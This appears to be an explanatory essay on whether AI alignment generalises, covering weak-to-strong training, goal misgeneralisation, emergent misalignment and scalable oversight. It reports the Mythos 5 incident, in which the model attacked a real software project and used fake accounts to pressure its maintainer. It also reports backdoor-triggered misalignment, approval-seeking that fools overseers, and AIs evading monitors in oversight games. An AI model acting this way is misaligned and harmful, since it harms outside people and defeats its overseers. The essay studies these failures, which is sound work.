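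Many of the gains shrank or disappeared on other datasets. One Qwen student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the harmlessness data it had learned from, but by only 0.52 on another harmlessness dataset. A student trained with the confidence method had a PGR of 1,537 per cent on its own data, but its transfer score on a different set was −0.39, where zero means no improvement on the teacher. The high PGR mostly reflects a weakness of the measure, which divides by the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on true labels. When that gap is a small fraction of a point, even a modest gain produces a very high PGR.

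Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels moves the student away from the general features it learned in pretraining and towards quirks of one dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its internal activity drifts far from that of the original model. In one test, ANCHOR raised the student's lead over its teacher on unfamiliar data from 0.60 to 4.41 points, and it was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one Qwen student trained with ANCHOR still scored 2.61 points below its weak teacher on a dataset about helpfulness, after beating that teacher on its own data.

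A company that checked only familiar cases would have missed this failure. The experiment tested how well a model predicts what annotators prefer, not whether a system's own values carry over to new situations.

### How far are people like small models?

Burns and colleagues were careful to say where their analogy might break, and replied to some of the difficulties with further experiments.

The most serious difficulty is that people's mistakes may be much easier to copy than a small model's. The engineers' errors follow patterns, such as trusting a well-written report, and a model trained on billions of pages written by people is very good at predicting what people will say. It has had no comparable training in predicting a smaller language model's mistakes. A future model may therefore learn the rule "approve what an engineer would approve" much more easily than the strong model in the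 experiment could learn to copy its weak supervisor.

Burns and colleagues reply that larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, the opposite of what one would fear. But their follow-up experiments show that the student's improvement depends heavily on the kind of error. In one, they made sets of weak labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. When the errors were random, the student did far better than its labels, for the same reason that averaging cancels the clerks' typing slips. When the student could reproduce the errors exactly, it hardly improved on its supervisor. In another experiment, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, so the student could simply copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence method it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

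These results make the reply rather weak. Larger students copied less in a setting where copying was hard, but a model trained on a great deal of human writing could probably copy people easily.

Another difficulty is that the strong models had already seen human-level answers. Their pretraining text contains science questions with correct answers, written by people who knew more than the weak supervisor, so the labels only had to bring out what the model had already read. No pretraining text contains correct assessments of superhuman grid plans. A model would have to work out for itself what makes such a plan sound, and that knowledge may be harder to bring out.

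To test this, Burns and colleagues used two image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that names the object in a picture correctly 56.6 per cent of the time. The two models reached 60.7 and 64.2 per cent when trained on AlexNet's labels, compared with 63.7 and 74.9 per cent when trained on true labels, which gives PGRs of 58 and 42 per cent. This is good evidence that weak labels can bring out knowledge the student never saw anyone state. But the difference between a teapot and a terrier is visible in the pictures, and it's unclear whether the difference between a sound plan and an unsound one would be as plain in a model's training data.

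The experiments also had true labels to score against, which the real case lacks. Burns and colleagues used these labels repeatedly while developing their methods, though they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets. They suggest looking for signs of success that don't require true labels, such as consistency among the student's answers. That would catch some failures, but a model that had learned the outlook of a consistent but mistaken engineer would also pass.

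*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that, for a simple class of students, no amount of unlabelled data can settle whether training by a weak supervisor helped. In its example, three coins *u*, *z* and *v* each come up +1 or −1, and the supervisor's label is always 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can represent *u* and *z* but not *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. Two worlds could share all of this and differ only in the true answer.

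| True answer | Supervisor's average squared error | Student's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ½*u* + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½*u* − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 |

In the first world, the student drops a part of the label that was right and ends up worse than its supervisor, while in the second it drops a part that was wrong and ends up better. The coins, the labels and the student's predictions are the same in both worlds, so a researcher who sees only these can't tell which world they are in.

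Li and Cai also prove that a limited number of correct labels is enough to decide, if they come from the task in question. The grid company can get such labels for its schedules, but not in time for the redesign.

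## Do values learned from people carry over to situations no human has met?

The grid company has no correct labels for its redesign, so it must rely on what its AI learned from notices, schedules and substations. The weak-to-strong experiments tested whether a model can still work out the right answer without such labels. The company also needs the AI to use what it works out for the customers' benefit, and training on familiar cases may not ensure that it does.

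Suppose the managers judge 10,000 of the AI's everyday decisions and get every one right. An AI that aims to do what is good for customers earns a perfect score, and so does an AI that aims to do whatever the managers would approve, because the good decision and the approved one are the same every time. The two aims lead to different actions only where the managers judge wrongly. With the redesign, the first AI would propose the better plan, and the second would propose the one with the more reassuring report.

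More training of this kind can't separate the two aims, and any mistakes in the labels favour the wrong one. Imagine a learner that uses Bayes' rule and expects a label to match the true aim 90 per cent of the time. A correct label fits both aims equally well. A label that records a manager's mistake fits only the aim of winning approval, so it multiplies the odds of that aim by 0.9/0.1, or 9. After *k* such mistakes,

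$$\frac{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{labels})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{labels})}=\frac{P(\text{approval})}{P(\text{good})}\times 9^{k}$$

If the odds start even, three mistakes among the 10,000 labels make approval 729 times as likely as the good to be the network's aim. With no mistakes, the odds don't change. The network's aim then depends on which of the two it learns more easily, given its design and earlier training, and the labels contain no information about that.

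Even when perfect labels reward the right behaviour, the system may still learn the wrong aim, which is a problem of inner alignment. Mistaken labels add an outer alignment problem, because the training signal then rewards the system for fooling people.

### A skilled system with the wrong aim

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained player still dodged the obstacles well but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

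When the researchers moved the coin in even a small percentage of the training levels, the player went for it much more often. They could make this change because they knew they wanted the player to get the coin. To do the same, the grid company would need training cases in which the good plan differs from the approved plan and somebody knows which is which.

If the managers once approved a substation that later flooded, they could now label that decision as bad. But an AI could fit the new label by aiming for what the managers would approve with hindsight. That is a better aim than immediate approval, but a plan whose faults nobody discovers would still satisfy it.

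### Two methods and their weaknesses

Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment is generalization." As systems become more capable, they work with more abstract concepts, in settings less like their training, and increasingly among other AIs. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to achieve the goal it was given, from value alignment, which is whether it acts reasonably when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. Value alignment matters more in the long run, and it has to hold whether or not the AI believes anyone is watching.

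Developers now use two main kinds of method. One is to have an AI evaluator reward conduct that fits a written specification. Pachocki considers this very effective in the average case but brittle, because it relies on training to cover the right situations. Pachocki's example is an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents followed a rule against tricking people into giving them access, but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Similarly, a grid AI might learn never to hide a cost but still hide a risk.

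The other kind of method draws on values the model absorbed from pretraining text. Developers choose data that encourages good conduct, or steer the model towards the well-behaved characters it has learned to imitate. Pachocki objects that these values may not persist through later training on very hard objectives. A model can keep producing thoughts that sound aligned while learning to adapt them to whatever completes the task. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

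Combining the methods helps only partly, because the grid company needs an AI trained hard enough to plan a national grid, and that training puts the AI's absorbed values at risk. The written specification would have to compensate for any values lost, in situations its writers had not imagined. Pachocki reports real progress and describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But there is no satisfactory theory of how training generalises, and Pachocki doubts that people will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Until then, developers can only find out how each system behaves by testing it.

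### Values absorbed from text

Optimists reply that the difficult part, getting machines to understand human values, has gone better than almost anyone expected. In 2019, leading AI researchers were still debating whether machines could ever do this, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, and there was no obvious way to begin teaching human values to a program that had only ever played Go against itself. Language models, by contrast, start by learning from human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because more speculative alignment work seemed pointless, told Transformer that a pretrained model "understands human values fairly innately now".

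Pretraining changes the odds above. A network trained from scratch might find approval easier to learn than goodness, because the labels record approval. A language model has a detailed concept of a fair price or a broken promise before anyone trains its conduct, so a written instruction to be honest can refer to concepts it has already learned.

The optimists also argue that companies release models in fairly small steps, so they can find failures, fix them and try again. Garriga-Alonso expects this to continue, because new models need a great deal of capital, improve slowly during training and have so far followed a smooth trend. If it does, no single model would suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Researchers also build models with deliberate faults, called model organisms, to test which remedies work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's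 Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, assuming no further progress in alignment research, from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent.

The claim about understanding is right, but it supports less than it seems to. Human writing also contains a great deal about flattery, salesmanship and how to please committees, so pretraining also makes it easier for an AI to learn to seek approval. People can correct an AI only if they notice its failures and survive them. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, describes the most fundamental problem as "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI has to turn down a catastrophic option the first time it really has one, and tests with harmless options can't fully show whether it will.

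Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that a small amount of training can disrupt a model's learned values across a wide range of subjects. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity or giving dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6 per cent.

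Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same insecure code mostly didn't either when the user in each example had asked for it to teach a security class. So the bad code mattered less than what it implied about the assistant that wrote it. The model seems to have a general concept of an assistant that harms its users, and the original examples moved it towards acting like one.

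This partly supports the optimists. If different kinds of bad conduct are linked inside a model, different kinds of good conduct may be too, and honesty about schedules could carry over to the redesign. But harm also spreads from a narrow source. If the grid company's judges unknowingly reward a few hundred plans that hide a cost, they may change how the AI behaves on subjects that have nothing to do with plans. They might not notice the change. In another version of the experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. It then answered unrelated questions almost entirely normally unless they contained that phrase.

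### Do abilities generalise further than values?

Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that the good conduct an AI shows in training will break down just when the AI becomes dangerous. Soares expects that an AI will at some point begin to work well in fields far from its training, such as bioengineering, but that its alignment will not carry over to them. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".

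The argument is that practical failures expose bad reasoning but not wrong goals. Accurate reasoning is much the same in every field, so many kinds of training teach it, and an engineer who reasons badly about bridges learns of the mistake when one falls. Learning systems therefore tend to become generally competent, whatever they are trying to do. Nothing comparable moves them towards the goals that people prefer, because a system can plan superbly for the wrong goal without any physical failure to correct it.

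Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and it produced appetites for food and sex that did this well at the time. People eventually understood genetic fitness, but they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. Soares expects something similar with an AI that has learned to let its operators switch it off. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so a system that reasons well enough will find that its trained habit conflicts with its plans, and it will probably abandon the habit.

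On this view, good results on tests of moral judgement offer little reassurance, because a model can learn the accepted answers to moral questions, as it does for chemistry questions, without acting on them. Soares concedes that this makes the theory hard to refute in advance, since most of the evidence that could have served as a warning has already appeared without persuading sceptics.

The evolutionary comparison is the weakest part of the case. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope objects that natural selection acted on genes and had no direct control over what each person learned. Developers train a model's behaviour directly and can change the training when they see problems. Selection also could not give our ancestors a motive to pursue genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model has the concept of fairness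 from the start. Beren Millidge goes further in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), arguing that a model's sense of what people want may carry over to new situations before its skills do, because it is usually easier to tell whether an outcome is good than to bring it about.

Steven Byrnes reviews the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and ends up mostly pessimistic. He traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI. An AI with a robust wish to help can apply it in situations it has never seen, as Millidge expects. It is less clear whether ordinary training produces a wish that robust, especially if the AI goes on to learn and invent things on its own.

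Developments since 2022 count against the sudden change Soares described. Models have gone well beyond their teachers in mathematics through a series of releases that developers could study. The asymmetry itself has held up better, as an incident in Britain showed.

### Knowing that an action is harmful, and doing it anyway

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project that had no connection to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI (2026). The attack caused no real-world harm.

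*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it carry on or asked it whether carrying on would do harm. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. Rewriting the summary to make clear that the target was a real person outside the test did not lower the rate of attacks (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*).

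The model's mistakes all left it free to continue, which suggests that it was not simply confused. In its written reasoning, it often concluded that the people were part of the simulation. Attacking simulated people would have hurt nobody, but the grounds for this conclusion were invalid. Confusion should also have produced some errors in the other direction, yet according to The Indian Express, the model never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real. In an earlier review of several incidents, Anthropic likewise found biased reasoning about whether Claude was on the real internet, along with a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task.

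When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that its generally available models have. Still, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies.

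The lack of a human teacher does not explain this failure, since any clerk at the grid company could say that breaking into a stranger's software is wrong, and so could Mythos 5. The unusual element was the pressure to finish a difficult task. The incident therefore gives reason to doubt that models will act on human values just because they understand them, and it closely matches the weakness that Pachocki describes. A grid AI with a strict cost target might reason its way to believing that a single line to the north will hold every winter.

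The variation between models gives the optimists some support. Some models attack in 83 per cent of runs and others hardly ever, presumably because their developers made them differently. Developers can look for the cause in this case because everyone agrees that the attack was wrong.

### When people have no view to copy

The redesign raises some questions that have no agreed answer. The plan might let the AI draw power from twenty million home batteries, adjust the heating in every house and set prices that gradually shift the times at which families cook and wash. People have views about theft, consent and advertising, but they formed those views from much simpler cases. Even a perfect record of what people think today would not settle whether the plan respects their wishes.

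In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that an AI should act on what people would want under better conditions rather than what they want now. These are the wishes we would have "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would predict them for humanity as a whole and act where the predicted wishes agree. The proposal is an ambitious version of the idea that an aligned plan is one people would choose if they understood it.

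The main objection is that the extrapolation has no unique result. Suppose a manager believes that every household deserves an equally reliable electricity supply and that money should go wherever it prevents the most hours of blackout. These principles conflict over a remote valley that is expensive to connect. If she first meets a family there who lost a parent in a power cut, she may give up the second principle. If she first sees how many city hospitals the same money would protect, she may give up the first. On both paths she learns true facts and thinks about them, and her present values don't determine which path to follow.

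Combining different people's values makes the problem harder. Suppose that, even after as much learning and reflection as possible, three equally large groups rank three plans in the orders *ABC*, *BCA* and *CAB*. Two-thirds of people then prefer *A* to *B*, two-thirds prefer *B* to *C*, and two-thirds prefer *C* to *A*. Whichever plan the AI picks, a majority would prefer the same alternative.

Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by proposing that the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes converge. That works for a question like whether to prevent a plague. With the grid, however, holding back means letting the existing power lines age, which is also a choice some groups would reject. Even the proposal's defenders don't recommend it for early systems. Soares calls it "prohibitively difficult as a goal to give humanity's first AGI", meaning the first AI with general human-level ability,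 and would give such a system a simple, limited goal instead.

### Extending a concept the way people would

An AI may be able to act well without first working out everything that humanity would ultimately want. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith sets out a more modest requirement, that an AI should extend human concepts to new cases in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

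People extend their values to new situations by starting from judgements they trust, looking for a principle that explains them, trying it on stranger cases, and revising the principle or the judgements until the two fit. Carlsmith calls this method human-like rather than correct, because some questions may have no correct answer that any intelligent being would reach. For example, different ways of refining the same moral outlook might lead to different conclusions about using pigs in medical experiments. People may still care a good deal that an AI refines their concepts the way they would, even though they could not fully describe how they do it.

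An AI needs the ability to reason like this and the disposition to do it. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability by default. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is similarly hopeful, partly because philosophy requires no laboratory and partly because a machine could presumably imitate whatever lets people make progress in it. The disposition is the bigger worry, as with Mythos 5, and it is unusually hard to train. Developers can test a forecaster's methods on questions whose answers are already known, but they have no such results for checking ethical judgements. Even if people later agree with a judgement, their agreement doesn't show that it was right.

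Carlsmith argues that an AI's values don't have to be exactly right, only good enough to withstand the pressure the AI will actually put on them. That pressure is far less for an assistant that tries to be honest than for a ruler of the universe that tries to maximise honesty. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that killing people or lying about its motives is wrong. It can ask people about many harder questions, and a wrong answer often does limited damage. Developers could therefore build AIs that are safe in the obvious ways first, then use those AIs to help with questions that need a finer understanding of human values.

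Manipulation is the exception that troubles Carlsmith. An advanced AI may be able to predict how people will react to everything it tells them, much better than any parent, teacher or advertiser can. Suppose the grid AI foresees that the board will approve the plan if the presentation opens with the savings but reject it if the presentation opens with the blackout risk, even though both versions contain the same facts. The AI could ask the board which order is fair, but it can also foresee how the wording of that question will affect the answer.

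We can't leave this problem to later, better systems, because people will be relying on AI advice while they build those systems. Carlsmith suggests training on examples of skilled people extending a principle to a new case during real work, and studying how models' values change when the models get to reflect. Doctors could supply some of the examples, since they have to decide what to tell a frightened patient first, but no doctor has ever known in advance which sentence would make the patient agree, so their examples can't show how to handle that knowledge.

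## Can people be helped to judge work they could not judge alone?

Inferring goals and relying on generalisation both depend on the AI to make up for what the grid company's engineers can't judge. The alternative is to help the engineers judge better. An engineer who can't judge the thirty-year redesign alone might judge it well with a thousand competent assistants, and AI can supply the assistants. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them.

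This looks circular, because the engineer has to trust the assistants. The usual answer is to start with assistants simple enough for her to check, use them to train slightly better ones, and repeat.

### Splitting the question

Christiano and colleagues turned this idea into a training algorithm, iterated amplification. It needs a person, here the engineer, and a model *X* that at first cannot do anything useful.

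1. The engineer takes a question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of *X* answer the smaller questions.
3. The engineer combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The learning algorithm trains *X* to give the combined answer directly, without the splitting.
5. The cycle repeats with the improved *X*.

Hubinger writes Amp(*X*) for the person working with access to *X*, so each cycle aims for

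$$X_{k+1}\approx \mathrm{Amp}(X_k)$$

As long as the engineer and several copies of *X* do better together than one copy does alone, *X* can learn from the group.

Suppose the question is whether redesign *A* or redesign *B* is better. An early *X* can only answer simple questions, such as how many power lines run into a given town under plan *B*. The engineer uses those answers to work out whether the town would lose power if one line failed, and *X* learns to answer that question directly. She can then ask it about every town in the north, and discovers that under plan *B* the whole region depends on a single line. A few cycles later, she can ask how reliable plan *B* is in winter, along with questions about construction costs and household bills, and copies of *X* read the pages she never does, including page 900.

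The engineer uses her own values when she combines the answers. For example, she has to decide how many hours of blackout in a remote valley are worth a billion euros, which no copy of *X* can look up. Christiano and colleagues hope that *X* will learn such judgements from the way people combine answers, while it is also learning the facts, without anyone writing down a separate reward.

They tested the algorithm on five puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one puzzle, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where an item ends up after, say, 40 applications of the rule. The program splits this into two questions, one about the first 20 applications and one about the next 20. It can work out two applications on its own by looking up the rule twice. Once *X* has learned those answers, the program can use them to work out four applications,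 then eight, and so on.

In *X*, a model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. The program had to demonstrate the splitting only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is good evidence that the cycle can run without collapsing. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the result is not evidence that people can split real questions, because the puzzles came with a known way to split them.

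If every cycle worked perfectly and the process never stopped, *X* would answer as the engineer would if she could consult unlimited copies of herself, each of whom could consult copies of her own. Paul Christiano named this ideal HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". If the engineer and each copy ask ten questions and the splitting goes six levels deep, the bottom level has a million copies of her.

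HCH is useful because people can ask whether they would trust it without also asking whether any training process would produce it. It would have far more time and attention than any real committee, but every member is a copy of the same engineer, so they all share her blind spots.

### Assistants that help with the verdict

Leike and colleagues proposed a similar method, recursive reward modelling, in which the assistants help a person score work rather than produce an answer. The engineer first trains an assistant on tasks she can judge alone. That assistant helps her judge the work of a second, more capable system, which then helps her judge the work of a third.

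Their example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading and assessing every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. For the redesign, assistants might simulate storms, check the cost estimates and summarise the contracts with private firms.

The list of jobs has to be complete. If no assistant checks some aspect of the work, the system in training can change that aspect in any way without lowering its score. A Lean proof has the same weakness, because it can't cover a condition nobody thought to add. Leike and colleagues suggest training one agent to propose the list and another to point out what is missing.

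Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried this sort of approach on whole novels, which averaged over 100,000 words. A simple procedure cut each book into sections. A version of GPT-3 summarised the sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the book. People demonstrated and compared summaries at each level, looking only at the text the model had received for that step, so they could train it without reading the books. Each demonstration or comparison would have cost more than 50 times as much to collect for whole books.

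The researchers paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15 per cent scored 5, scores that summaries by human readers also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events. The finished summaries also scored lower than the summaries produced at any single level, because mistakes at each level carried into the next.

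### Do assisted people judge better?

A fair test of assisted judgement needs a task that the judges can't do well but for which somebody knows the right answers. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than experts. The less skilled group tries to get good results from the model, using whatever help the researchers want to test. The experts take no part until the end, when they mark the results.

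Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2022, using exam questions and questions about long passages. People working with a model were more accurate than either the people or the model alone, according to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024).

Another form of help is a critique, in which an AI points out a flaw and leaves the person to confirm it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find faults in summaries of stories and articles. Those who also saw up to eight critiques written by a model found about 50 per cent more faults. When a human writer had deliberately hidden a flaw in a summary, people with critiques found it 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people working alone. The critiques don't seem to have made people more gullible,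 since the writers of those summaries considered 71 per cent of the assisted group's criticisms valid, compared with 73 per cent of the unassisted group's.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to record each one. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train a critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically spent about fifty minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

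CriticGPT also invented bugs. People who worked with it caught about as many problems as it did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. The researchers also had it criticise ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it named a problem, a person who read the critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without a critique, a second reviewer rated such answers substantially lower 6 per cent of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT had found something to criticise.

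Critics were much worse when the researchers left out the planted bugs and trained them only on unaltered code. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters disagreed more about which critique was right when nobody had told them where the bug was. The grid company could train a critic for its redesign by planting flaws in old plans, but its engineers can only plant flaws they can think of. The critic is ultimately meant to help train systems that write better code, but McAleese and colleagues did not test whether it does, because the experiment would have cost too much.

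More recent results are less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested over 420 members of the public on knowledge, fact-checking, careful reading and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9 per cent of the questions right, while a majority vote of the people got 49.9 per cent. The best rule for choosing between the two, based on how confident each was, got 69.3 per cent. The study was far too small to show that this 0.4-point gain was real. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which questions these were.

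Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the questions the AI was least sure about. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the AI's own 37.7. But it rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. Much of the gain therefore came from persuading people to agree with the AI, which is little use for oversight because a supervisor is there to catch the AI's errors.

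The form of the help seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts in AI answers. But they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. Displaying only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. This suggests that the grid company should have its assistants show the engineers the storm simulation without giving an opinion of the plan.

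The participants in the 2026 study were not experts, and grid engineers might add more. Even so, the contrast with 2022 is worrying. People are most useful as supervisors when they know things the AI doesn't, and each new model leaves fewer of those things. Companies don't seem to depend on these methods yet. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

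### Questions that do not come apart

In the second kind of help that Xu and colleagues tested, the AI split each question into about nine parts, passed the parts it was unsure of to people, and then combined all the answers. The table shows how this changed people's accuracy. Each figure is based on a small number of questions.

| Type of question | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Understanding a long passage | +25 |
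| Very hard academic questions | +18 |
| Facts that need a web search | +10 |
| Detecting deception | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −41.7 |

The approach failed on deception, where people had to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. When the conversation was about gardening, the model dividing up the task wrote questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

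Wu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with novels. Their model mistook a request for the heroine's hand in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal, though anyone who had read the whole chapter would know it was an invitation to dance. A detective story may depend on a detail in chapter two that looks trivial until chapter thirty. Resentment between two characters can build up through remarks each too slight to mention in a chapter summary, so the summary of the book leaves it out.

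Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they would probably get the dance right. But amplification is meant for cases in which the person can't take in the whole, and people can't take in any more than before. Suppose the grid fails in year nineteen because a pricing rule, a battery contract and a long cold spell interact. An engineer who asks about each one separately may be told each time that there is nothing to worry about. Some knowledge is also hard to pass on through answers. A strong Go player learns to recognise a bad position by playing thousands of games, and a large team of beginners who had only discussed the rules could not gain that ability by asking each other questions.

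People who each understand only part of a problem can still provide some information about the whole. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses specialists who can't give the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. Suppose a blackout has ten possible causes, and each has a specialist who can tell only whether that cause was responsible. For each blackout, the company picks at random one of the nine specialists whose cause was not responsible. If the AI's diagnosis is wrong, there is a one-in-nine chance that this specialist can rule it out. So if the specialists reject 4 per cent of the AI's diagnoses, about 9 × 4, or 36 per cent, are wrong. This gives the company an estimate of the AI's accuracy, even though no specialist could have made the diagnosis. The calculation assumes that every cause falls within some specialist's field, which is not true of the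 year-nineteen failure.

Christiano and colleagues have several replies to the claim that hard problems don't divide. The splitting doesn't have to be efficient, because *X* gets a useful lesson whenever the team does even slightly better than one copy. Copies can work one after another, so the engineer can follow up on a surprising answer, and this might lead her from the pricing rule to the cold spell. *X* itself doesn't have to think in pieces, because it learns only the final answers and may find its own way of seeing the problem as a whole. Companies and governments also already do things that no individual could, even though their staff have careers and rivalries that copies of *X* would not have.

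These replies make it plausible that amplification would produce a much better judge than one engineer, but they don't show that it would be better at everything. If nobody in the team ever asks how the parts of a plan interact, *X* can improve for years on costs and cables and still be no better at detecting interactions than the engineer was at the start, even as the combined answers look more and more expert.

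### Small errors in large teams

A divided question also gives mistakes more places to enter. Suppose the verdict on a redesign depends on 100 sub-answers, each of them 99 per cent reliable. If errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

With 1,000 sub-answers, it falls to about 1 in 23,000.

Leike and colleagues call the build-up of errors an important open question, but think training might reduce it, for example by using groups of agents. If three independent assistants answer each of the 100 questions and the majority answer is used, each answer is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the chance that all are right rises from 37 to 97 per cent. Many errors also don't matter, since a slightly wrong cable price rarely changes the verdict. Contradictions between answers can reveal other errors. In Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, the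 program returned a question mark when the sub-answers were inconsistent.

As with the panel of engineers, voting does not remove mistakes that the voters share, and copies of one model may share many. A system trying to deceive its supervisors will look for a question that they all get wrong.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often weaker overseers would win against such an opponent. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop another system. In one, a model hides malicious behaviour in a program and the overseer inspects the code. Each model got two skill ratings, *E*<sub>G</sub> as an overseer and *E*<sub>H</sub> as an opponent, on the Elo scale used in chess:

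$$P(\text{overseer wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, taken from a public ranking based on users' choices between models. On that scale, a lead of 400 points means users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The fitted lines give the following estimates for a system 400 points above its initial overseer.

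| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate between two AIs | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The chances generally fall further as the gap grows. These figures already account for oversight in stages, where each system that passes inspection oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Whether stages help depends on who has the advantage when overseer and opponent are equally capable. The table below applies the researchers' formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that skill at both roles rises one point for each point of general ability.

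| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One stage | Two stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |

Two smaller steps are safer than one big one when the advantage is large, but with no advantage, each extra step only adds another chance to fail. This is a problem for amplification and recursive reward modelling, since both depend on many small steps.

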